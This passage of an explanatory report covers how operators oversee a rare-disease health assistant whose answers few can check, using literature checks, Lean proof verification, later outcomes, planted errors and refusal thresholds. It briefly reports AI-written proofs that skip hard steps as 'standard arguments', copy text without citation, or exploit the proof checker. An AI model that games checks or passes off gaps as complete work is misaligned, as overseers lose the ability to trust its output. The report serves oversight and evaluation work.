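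Both studies started from papers that an author had already cited. The health assistant may give no reference for a claim, in which case the checker must also find the right paper. The collection should include official prescribing information and treatment guidelines, since they cover many questions about drugs that journal articles do not.

The overall share can hide the claims that matter most. Suppose the operator checks 200 rare-disease answers with five claims each, and 570 of the 1,000 claims receive a verdict. If 200 of the claims concern doses and drug interactions and only 60 of those receive one, the checkable share is 57 per cent overall but 30 per cent where a mistake could injure a child. The operator should report:

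- the numbers of claims supported, contradicted and without evidence, with technical failures counted separately
- the same numbers for high-stakes claims alone
- the share of answers in which every high-stakes claim received a verdict
- how many supported claims rest on a single case report or on an abstract alone
- the collections searched and the date of the search
- the checker's error rate on a random sample of its verdicts, including "no evidence found"

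A pharmacist or librarian can review most of that sample. Specialists are more useful for the claims without evidence, because they may know of a paper the search missed or recognise that a claim is false.

The share of answers in which every high-stakes claim received a verdict is the hardest figure to inflate. An assistant can raise the overall share of checkable claims by adding the supported claim "OTC deficiency is a genetic disorder" to every reply, but the repeat dose remains as uncertain as before.

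## Checking answers by formal proof or later outcomes

The literature can't settle a claim that nobody has studied, but two other checks don't rely on published research or require an expert to read the whole answer. If the answer is a formal mathematical proof, a program can verify every step, which gives near-certainty but only for a narrow range of questions. If the answer is a prediction, such as a diagnosis, the operator can wait and compare it with what happened. The operator can grade many answers about rare diseases this way, but they are not a representative sample of all the assistant's answers.

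### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks the proofs. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, it contains only what is needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives a simple example, a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. The kernel evaluates both sides, finds the same value and accepts the proof.

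Longer proofs combine many small steps. To prove that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, an author can show that the formula holds for n = 0, and that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. The kernel checks both parts and the rule that joins them. Some AI solutions in First Proof's second batch skipped their hardest steps by saying that they followed from "standard arguments". An author who skipped the second part of this proof in the same way would get an error message.

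*Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean checks only the proof's validity, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid, but someone still has to read the theorem's statement to understand what has been proved.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the health assistant's developer wants to prove that its dose calculator never takes a child over the daily limit. The developer measures everything in whole milligrams and asks Lean to check this statement:

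for all natural numbers limit, taken and dose: limit − (taken + dose) ≥ 0

The statement holds for every overdose and doesn't include the calculator, although it seems to mean that the child's remaining allowance never falls below zero. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction stops at zero. If the limit is 100, the child has taken 80 and the new dose is 50, Lean evaluates 100 − 130 as 0, and 0 ≥ 0 is true. The result is at least 0 for any dose, so Lean accepts a one-line proof.

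A better version requires that taken + D ≤ limit whenever taken ≤ limit, where D is the dose the calculator returns. But if the developer adds a condition that no child meets, such as a weight below zero, the statement is true whatever dose the calculator returns, because it applies to no cases.

Testing the statement on cases with a known answer is one way to catch such mistakes. An overdose should make the statement false, and if it doesn't, the translation is wrong. A pharmacist who can't read Lean could still supply the cases.

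In research mathematics, even checking the statement can require a rare specialist. The dispute over OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture was about whether the groups in it met the conjecture's conditions, not whether the proof's steps followed logically. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* adds a step in which a model compares the statement proved with the problem assigned. This may catch a proof of the wrong theorem, but the model's judgment can be wrong, like any AI judge's.

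### Proofs that exploit the checker

A proof can also mislead by exploiting the software. The Lean manual describes four checks of increasing strength:

- A double check mark in the editor shows that the kernel accepted the proof, but the proof may rely on an unfinished one elsewhere.
- A list of the axioms used exposes unfinished proofs and added assumptions. An ordinary proof needs at most three standard axioms.
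- A tool called lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches some attempts to bypass it.
- A tool called Comparator takes the statement from a file that a trusted person wrote, builds the proof in isolation, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, so an overseer should check them with Comparator. According to its description on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, Comparator can also run a second kernel, so the result holds if either kernel is correct. The trusted statement may still contain human error.

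### First Proof's trouble with ordinary proofs

The First Proof project shows how hard it is to judge proofs without such a checker. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research in fields from stochastic analysis to numerical linear algebra. One question was whether every network contains a fairly large set of points with only weak connections among themselves. The mathematicians had solved each question in about five pages and had never put the answers online. They kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions with an AI system.

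The organisers set no formal grading scheme. A statement can have several proofs or counterexamples, so a human expert had to read each attempt, even when a correct answer was already known. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". They also couldn't always tell how much of the work the AI had done without human help.

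Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that the organisers planned to pay anonymous reviewers for the second batch from grants and AI companies' donations. Abouzaid and colleagues carried out the plan in June, running the AI systems themselves, hiding the systems' identities behind animal names, and giving each referee modest research funding. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. The method worked, but the organisers can't reuse the problems because the solutions are now public.

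### The exponent of matrix multiplication

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated paper on how fast a computer can multiply two large matrices, or tables of numbers. The usual method takes about n³ multiplications for matrices with n rows and columns. Researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371 by 2024, and many expected the true value to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). OpenAI's paper presents a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, and OpenAI has also formalised the result in Lean.

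The paper depends on several other new manuscripts, but the formal statement, which OpenAI supplied as a Comparator file, is short and readable. It defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. It states that the best achievable exponent is 9/4 over every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide).

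Maier compared this statement with the paper and found that the paper's main theorem also allows programs to divide, while the formal version does not. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. The paper also states that multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n of at least 2, but the formal proof doesn't cover that bound. An overseer should record this kind of gap, because "formally verified" applies only to the formal statement.

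Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in OpenAI's October release invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Maier notes that none of the three had a formal proof. A proof assistant's kernel would not have accepted the faulty step.

### Mathematicians' objections

Some mathematicians object that machine-written proofs are unreadable. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), users discussed a proof about the distribution of prime numbers, much of it generated by an AI system called Gauss. Matthew Ballard remarked on its "monster proof bodies" and asked how much computer memory Gauss would save if its developers trained it to abstract statements more. Adam Topaz asked how much of the code people had written, and Auguste Poiroux listed the files Gauss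 had generated and those it had adapted from an existing project.

Readability matters little to an overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but it matters more to anyone who wants to learn from the proof. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the matrix paper also contained a major result about detecting repeated items in a list. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed it, and two outside mathematicians found it by reading the proof.

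Others object to how companies use the tools. After the October release, an independent group of professional mathematicians urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The group saw publishing more than 700 documents at once as a display of power rather than scholarship, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (金融界, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company welcomes scrutiny, corrects errors and withdraws papers it can't repair. This approach leaves much of the checking to other people. In Scientific American, the mathematician Daniel Litt warns that the profession is not adapting to what is coming, as subtly wrong AI proofs threaten to overwhelm the people who could check them.

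Requiring a formal proof with each submission would remove much, but not all, of that burden. Several AI solutions in First Proof's second batch copied phrasing and even labels from the problem author's earlier paper without citing it. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't detect plagiarism or show whether the theorem is worth proving.

Formal proof can do little to check the health assistant's answers. Lean can verify that the calculator respects the daily limit, but not that the limit is safe for a child with a urea cycle disorder. For most medical questions, an operator without a specialist has to wait for evidence from the patient.

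### Grading an answer by what happened

A later event can supply the ground truth that was missing when the assistant answered. A genetic test may confirm or rule out a suggested disease. A court ruling can show whether a prediction about a planning appeal was correct, and an experiment can test a prediction that a drug blocks an enzyme.

The operator has to save the answer, its date and the information available at the time, and decide in advance what will count as correct. Comparing a suggested disease with a test result then takes far less expertise than making the diagnosis. Comparing a legal answer with a court's ruling needs more care, because the court may decide the case on a ground that the question didn't cover.

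The operator can also test a model on past cases whose answers are now known. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, did this with RaDaR, an open model trained to diagnose rare diseases. They collected the records of 113 patients from two Chinese hospitals who all had a confirmed rare disease that their clinicians had not suspected at the first visit. For each visit, they gave RaDaR everything recorded up to that point and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses.

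The researchers then compared the first visit at which RaDaR identified the disease with the first at which clinicians recorded suspecting it or ordered a test specific to it. They cut off the record of the last visit just before clinicians did either, so RaDaR couldn't base its answer on their suspicion.

RaDaR identified the disease before the clinicians did in 69 patients (61 per cent) and at the same visit in 29. It missed the disease in the other 15. On average it was 1.6 visits, or 1.9 months, earlier (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.6 to 3.2 months). In 13 patients it was more than three months earlier.

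These results probably make RaDaR look better than it is. The study left out patients whose disease the clinicians had suspected at once, which removed the cases in which clinicians did best. The test also stopped at the visit when clinicians first recorded a suspicion, so it couldn't show how much later RaDaR would have found the diseases it missed. Clinicians may have considered a disease without writing it down, while RaDaR could list ten at every visit without penalty. And because every patient had a rare disease, the study doesn't show how often RaDaR would send people without a rare disease for needless tests.

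### A randomised trial with known diagnoses

Chen and colleagues also tested whether RaDaR helps physicians. They randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to use either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR. Each physician diagnosed five real cases with confirmed rare diseases, first unaided and then with the assigned help. The analysis excluded eight physicians who did not finish.

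| | Internet alone | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong diagnoses held with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 32), and physicians in both groups spent about the same time per case. But the last row is worrying, because multiplying it by each group's error rate shows that physicians were confidently wrong in about 20 per cent of cases with the internet alone and 33 per cent with RaDaR. The errors that remained with RaDaR were harder to catch, because a confident physician is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

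The trial is stronger evidence than the comparison of visits because it randomly assigned who used RaDaR. But it used written cases with known answers, so it doesn't show whether patients would receive better treatment.

### Why resolved cases mislead

Later outcomes can be used to check an answer only if the case is resolved. Suppose 1,000 parents ask the health assistant what might explain their child's symptoms. After a year, 200 of the children have a confirmed diagnosis, and the assistant had suggested it for 160 of them. Its accuracy is 80 per cent on the resolved cases but could be between 16 and 96 per cent on all 1,000. The 800 unresolved cases are probably harder, because diseases with a reliable test are easier to confirm.

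The assistant's answer can also affect which cases get resolved. Suppose 100 children have the same disease and the assistant suggests it for 60 of them. Their physicians order the test and confirm the disease in 50. Among the 40 children for whom the assistant missed it, physicians eventually diagnose only 10. The assistant was right in 50 of the 60 confirmed cases across both groups, so its accuracy appears to be 83 per cent, although its true rate is 60 per cent.

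A correct warning can look wrong when it prevents the harm it predicted. If the assistant sends a vomiting infant to hospital and prompt treatment keeps the ammonia down, the record shows a child who never became seriously ill. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in the comparison of visits because the clinicians never saw RaDaR's suggestions. An operator can avoid it too by running a new model on incoming cases without showing anyone its answers. This doesn't work for answers that parents have already read.

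Outcomes also arrive late. In the RaDaR study, patients waited an average of 46 months from their first symptoms until clinicians suspected the disease, and most assistants will have changed models several times by then. Testing the current model on old cases avoids the wait, but its training data may include published cases. Using private hospital records reduces this risk.

Finally, a good decision can have a bad outcome. Suppose one treatment helps 80 per cent of patients and another helps 60 per cent. If one patient receives each, there is a 12 per cent chance that only the worse treatment works. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 80 patients per treatment. If only a dozen people are known to have the disease, their outcomes can't reliably show which treatment is better. A diagnosis is easier to check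 because a good test shows fairly directly whether it was right.

### Which questions allow either check

Formal proof is suitable if someone can write the question as an exact statement that follows from accepted definitions and premises, and someone available can confirm that the statement matches the question. Later outcomes are suitable if an event will settle the question soon enough for the result to apply to the current model, and someone will record that event whatever the assistant answered. There must also be enough cases to average out luck, unless the event directly shows whether the answer was right.

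| Question | Formal proof | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem in a narrow field true? | Yes, if someone can check the statement | No |
| Can the dose calculator exceed its set limit? | Yes | Only after an overdose |
| Which rare disease explains these symptoms? | No | Yes, if a reliable test follows |
| Will this planning appeal succeed? | No | Yes, if the court decides that point |
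| Will this drug improve the child's schooling in ten years? | No | Too late for the current model |
| How much of a vomited dose should the parent repeat? | No | Too few comparable cases |

An operator should apply the test to each claim rather than to the whole answer. Lean could verify the arithmetic for a repeat dose if someone supplied the amount the infant had absorbed, but that amount is unknown. The infant's recovery would not show that the dose was right either, because the infant might have recovered after a smaller one.

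## Deciding what to do with answers no one can check

All the checks described so far may be unreliable for a question such as how much of a dose to repeat after a patient vomits. Using several weak checks together can catch errors that a single check would miss, but not if they all miss the same errors. When no check can assess an answer, the operator has to decide what the assistant may say.

### How much several weak checks miss

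Suppose a literature check, an AI judge and a pharmacist using an AI critique each miss 30 per cent of wrong answers. If their misses are unrelated, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, of wrong answers would get past all three. That is about 15 of the health assistant's 560 bad answers a month.

Now suppose that 20 per cent of the errors are invisible to all three, perhaps because nobody has published the relevant fact. Each check still misses 30 per cent overall, so it misses one in eight of the visible errors. The share that gets past all three is:

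20% + 80% × (1/8)³ = 20.2%

About 113 bad answers now get past the checks instead of 15, and a fourth check with the same blind spot would catch less than one more a month. AI judges tend to make the same errors, so an operator shouldn't multiply the checks' miss rates without evidence that the misses are independent. If the operator knows only that each check misses 30 per cent of bad answers, the combined miss rate could be anything from 0 to 30 per cent.

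The errors that the checks catch don't reveal the blind spot. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them appear in the next. Here, the literature check and the AI judge each catch 392 errors, and the judge catches 343, or 87.5 per cent, of those the literature check catches. If the judge catches the same share of all errors, there are 448 in total. This estimate leaves out the 112 errors that neither check can detect.

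Extra checks also reject more good answers. If each of three checks wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good answers, independently of the others, requiring an answer to pass all three means rejecting about 2,770 good answers a month.

### Finding shared misses with planted errors

The operator can measure how much the checks' misses overlap by running the same planted errors through every check. If three checks each miss 30 per cent of 200 planted errors and their misses are unrelated, five or six errors should get past all three. If 40 do, the checks tend to miss the same errors, and all three together probably miss between 15 and 26 per cent of errors like these. The operator should then look for what the 40 have in common. If most are omitted warnings, for example, it can add a check that searches for warnings about the patient's disease.

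Planting errors works only where someone knows the right answer. Nobody can knowingly plant an error in the advice about the vomited dose, because changing "half" to "all of it" might make the answer correct.

A recently settled question can partly substitute for one that is still open. The operator takes a fact that physicians established in the past year, removes the papers that report it from the literature checker's collection, and submits a wrong version. The checks should report that they found no evidence. If they approve the wrong version, they will probably approve wrong answers to open questions too. The models must have been trained before the discovery, or they may already have learned the answer.

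If no such test is possible, the operator should assume the checks catch nothing. The *unchecked remainder* consists of answers that no available check can assess with useful accuracy.

### Six ways to respond

The operator can choose among six responses to a question in the unchecked remainder. The table applies them to the vomited dose.

| Response | What the parent receives | When it is reasonable |
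|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | A repeat dose | A mistake would do little harm |
| Answer with stated uncertainty | A dose and the reason for doubting it | The user can act on the doubt |
| Give sources only | The prescribing information and any case reports | The user can interpret them |
| Refer to a person | The number of the on-call metabolic team | Someone qualified will respond in time |
| Decline | A statement that the assistant won't advise on this | A wrong answer is worse than none |
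| Withhold the capability | No dose advice for any urea cycle disorder | Refusing case by case is unreliable |

The assistant can combine several of these in one reply. It could tell the parent that nobody has established the right repeat dose, send them to the metabolic team or an emergency department at once, and say that the staff will ask for the child's weight, the drug, the dose and the time of vomiting. It could still answer a question about inheritance.

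If every answer ends with a warning to consult a doctor, the warning doesn't help parents tell a well-supported answer from a guess. A useful statement of uncertainty is specific, such as "this dose comes from one case report". Someone should also test referrals by calling the phone numbers at night to find out whether anyone answers.

Withholding a capability is crude, but it may be the only dependable option for the most dangerous questions. Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, so an assistant that declines one parent's question may answer the same question when another parent words it differently.

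### How confident an assistant should be before it answers

Let B be the benefit of a right answer and H the harm of a wrong one, both compared with the parent getting no advice from anyone. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average gain from giving it is pB − (1 − p)H. This is positive when:

p > H/(H + B)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 99 per cent. C. Chow analysed this trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970.

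The formula assumes that a parent who gets no answer from the assistant gets no advice at all. If D is the average value of what parents do after a refusal, the assistant should answer when:

p > (H + D)/(H + B)

Suppose B is 1 and H is 9. If the AI withholds its answer and every parent reaches a metabolic team that is right 99 per cent of the time, D is 0.99 − 0.01 × 9, or 0.9, and the threshold rises to 99 per cent. If half of the parents instead follow an online forum that is right 60 per cent of the time and the rest get no advice, D is −1.5 and the threshold falls to 75 per cent. It can therefore be right to withhold an answer from a family near a specialist hospital but give the same answer to a family without one.

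### Why confidence from common questions misleads

A confidence threshold works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy on the topic. Suppose that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time for common illnesses but 60 per cent of the time for rare ones. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the answers about rare illnesses do net harm, averaging three times the benefit of a right answer.

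In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the recorded findings of 2,000 patients with confirmed diagnoses and asked for up to five possible diseases, with a confidence for each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked the right disease first in 48.2 per cent of cases when the disease affected at least 1 person in 100,000, but in only 18.6 per cent when it was rarer. Eight small open models did so in at most 4.6 per cent of cases of the rarer diseases. Models' stated confidence remained far too high on these diseases, although some models gave their right answers more confidence than their wrong ones.

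Better confidence scores can't make a model reliable if it is seldom right, unless it answers very few cases. A model with 4.6 per cent accuracy gets 46 of 1,000 cases right. If it answers only 100 of them, at most 46 per cent of those answers can be right, even if it picks the cases perfectly. If a model is right on a share p of all cases and answers a share c, its accuracy on the cases it answers cannot exceed p/c. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could in principle do well by answering a tenth of the rarer cases, but if it answered half of them, its accuracy on those could not exceed 37 per cent.

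A simpler program that compares findings with disease profiles did better at choosing when to answer. Jiang and colleagues selected the 10 per cent of cases in which its best-scoring disease was furthest ahead of the second. The program was right in 71 per cent of these cases (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 80), so about three in ten of the patients would have received a confident wrong diagnosis. The patient records were probably more complete than what a parent would type.

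The gap between the two best scores is weak evidence of whether the right answer is among the candidates. When the researchers removed relevant documents from a collection of scientific abstracts, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting that none remained. An assistant therefore needs a separate way to detect when a disease is missing from its sources.

Another approach, *conformal prediction*, uses cases with known answers to set a threshold that keeps errors below a promised rate. But Jiang and colleagues found that errors exceeded that rate on diseases absent from those cases, and about a quarter of the health assistant's future queries concern diseases missing from its sample. Pal and colleagues warn that even if the rate holds on average, errors may be concentrated in poorly covered topics. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80 per cent accuracy on the most confident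 tenth of cases would take about 26,600 cases of very rare disease. The four specialists would need nearly 17 months to judge just the 2,660 cases answered.

Asking a model to abstain is no more dependable. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the open model Qwen3-14B declined to answer 22 per cent of medical questions when it had the option, but only 1 per cent when the prompt also contained worked examples. More than a third of its answers were still wrong. Training can help. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that a model trained to state its confidence more accurately made fewer wrong recommendations on medical images by abstaining when unsure, while untrained models made recommendations regardless of difficulty. Those were multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score than open advice.

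### The case for and against declining

In the running example, the assistant gets 1,800 of its 2,000 high-stakes answers right each month and 200 wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the benefits and harms cancel out.

An assistant has more reason to decline a question when nobody can check its answer. A parent who gives the wrong dose may never learn that the advice was at fault, and the assistant may repeat that advice to every family that asks. The operator also can't know whether 10 or 40 per cent of the answers are wrong.

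But refusing has drawbacks that the operator's usual figures don't measure. If the assistant declined all 2,000 high-stakes queries, its measured failure rate would fall from 2.8 to 2 per cent, but it would also withhold 1,800 correct answers. Many of these families have few alternatives, and some parents will turn to a less careful chatbot. More than 90 per cent of rare diseases have no approved treatment, and Zhan and colleagues note that families often deal with clinicians who know little about the condition.

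Users may also misread a refusal. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its output than when they had no model, because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Refusals can also be more common for some groups of patients than for others. In Jiang and colleagues' own test, the program marked no diagnosis as confident for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings. It was right for 19 per cent of them, not much below the 24 per cent for patients with eight to eleven findings.

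There is little direct evidence on what people do with AI advice about rare diseases. Only one of the twelve studies in Zhan and colleagues' review used structured patient data. In the RaDaR trial, physicians were right more often with the tool than without it, but they were also confidently wrong more often. Nobody has shown whether families do better when an AI gives an uncertain answer or when it refuses to answer.

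The assistant should usually withhold only the claim that nobody can check, rather than decline the whole query. Suppose a parent asks about a dose. If a qualified person can respond in time, the assistant should withhold the dose and refer the parent to that person. If nobody can, showing the evidence and its limits may be better than refusing. The operator and its clinicians should decide in advance which approach to use for each kind of question, because the model's confidence is least reliable on questions that few people can judge.

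### What to log and when to review it

In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, a specialist warns that many health organisations have no consistent way to link a safety event to a particular AI system. So for each rare-disease query, the operator should store the question, the answer or refusal, the model version, the sources, the result of every check and the rule that determined the response. Confirming a rare disease can take years, so the operator should keep these records as long as privacy law and users' consent allow.

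The operator should also contact a random sample of consenting families a few days later, including those whose questions the assistant declined. It can ask whether they reached a clinician, what the clinician advised and what the family did. The operator can't estimate D, the value of what parents do instead, without responses from the families the assistant declined to answer.

Users need a way to report problems from within the conversation, and shouldn't have to prove that the AI caused them. A national reporting scheme alone is not enough. HTN (2026) reports that respondents to a British consultation described under-reporting and low awareness of the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report suspected problems with medicines and medical devices. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) describes American guidance that recommends making confidential reports to independent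 bodies and including AI incidents in existing safety systems. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety, because parents often can't recognise a wrong answer.

Duke-Margolis (2026), a health-policy institute, notes that the American guidance counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as safety events, so a review need not wait for an injury. Reasonable triggers are:

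- one credible report of serious harm or a near miss, which suspends that kind of answer the same day
- a specialist's rejection of a high-stakes answer
- a new drug warning, guideline or case report on an unchecked question
- a change of model, instructions or literature collection
- a rise in the share of queries about diseases absent from the sample

A trigger based on the failure rate is slow to detect a rise in failures. Suppose the operator reviews the system whenever perfectly accurate specialists find at least ten failures in a month's random sample of 160 answers. At the usual failure rate of 2.8 per cent, this causes a false alarm about once in five years. But if the rate doubles, the sample reaches ten failures in only about four months out of ten.

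### What the rules require of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

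Another article covers the overseers' qualifications. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". These organisations must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents. Neither article specifies that an overseer must be able to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one, and an overseer who can't do that can't know when to stop the system.

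These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, including medical devices. A health assistant that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment would probably fall under the later date. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, lists eleven changes made by the amendment, none of them to the wording of Article 14 or 26.

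The requirements for medical devices may still change. The amendment lets the European Commission limit some duties, including those in Article 14, where product law already gives equal protection. It also states that the separate duty to support staff's AI literacy doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. Official technical standards could eventually define "competence" more precisely, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, has appeared.

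The UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, published a commission's proposals for future rules in September 2026 (MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026)). The government has accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), but they are not yet binding. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that the commission recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for risks they can't realistically manage. A pharmacist who must approve doses for a disease they have never seen is in that position.

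An operator should therefore set a stricter standard than the legal one. For each kind of question, the operator should name the people qualified to judge the answers. If no one is qualified, it should record that, and a senior manager should take responsibility for the assistant's answers.

### A model report

The invented report below covers six months of the health assistant's work with one model. The specialists gave 960 verdicts. Half were on a random sample of 381 answers, including up to two more verdicts on any answer that the first specialist rejected. The other half were on answers about diseases that had too few verdicts.

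The specialists rejected 21 of the 381 answers, or 5.5 per cent. If each specialist errs 12.9 per cent of the time, this procedure rejects about 86 per cent of bad answers and 3.1 per cent of good ones. Correcting for these errors gives an estimated failure rate of (5.5 − 3.1)/(86 − 3.1), or 2.9 per cent. The intervals for failure rates are calculated as if the specialists' error rate were known exactly, so the real uncertainty is greater.

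| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Scope | 120,000 rare-disease queries, excluding conversations with attachments |
| Diseases absent from the sample | 25% of future queries (22 to 28%) |
| Judged coverage, at least three verdicts | 40% by disease, 5% by disease and kind of question |
| Failure rate before the decisions below | 2.9% (0.4 to 6.3%), or 80 to 1,260 wrong answers a month |
| Failure rate for high-stakes answers | 9% (0 to 26%), from 38 random answers |
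| Checks on every answer | Literature check and AI judge |
| Check on flagged answers | Pharmacist with an AI critique |
| Planted errors that passed every check | 40 of 200 (15 to 26%), all about documented facts |
| Unchecked remainder | 6,400 answers a month (32%), of which 1,400 are high-stakes |
| Decision on the 1,400 | Withhold doses and drug recommendations, refer to an on-call team, answer the other parts |
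| Decision on the other 5,000 | Answer, stating what evidence is missing |
| Follow-up after referral | 78 of 100 sampled families reached a clinician the same day |
| Responsible person | Medical director, who is not qualified to judge the 1,400 answers |
| Next review | In three months, or at once after a trigger |
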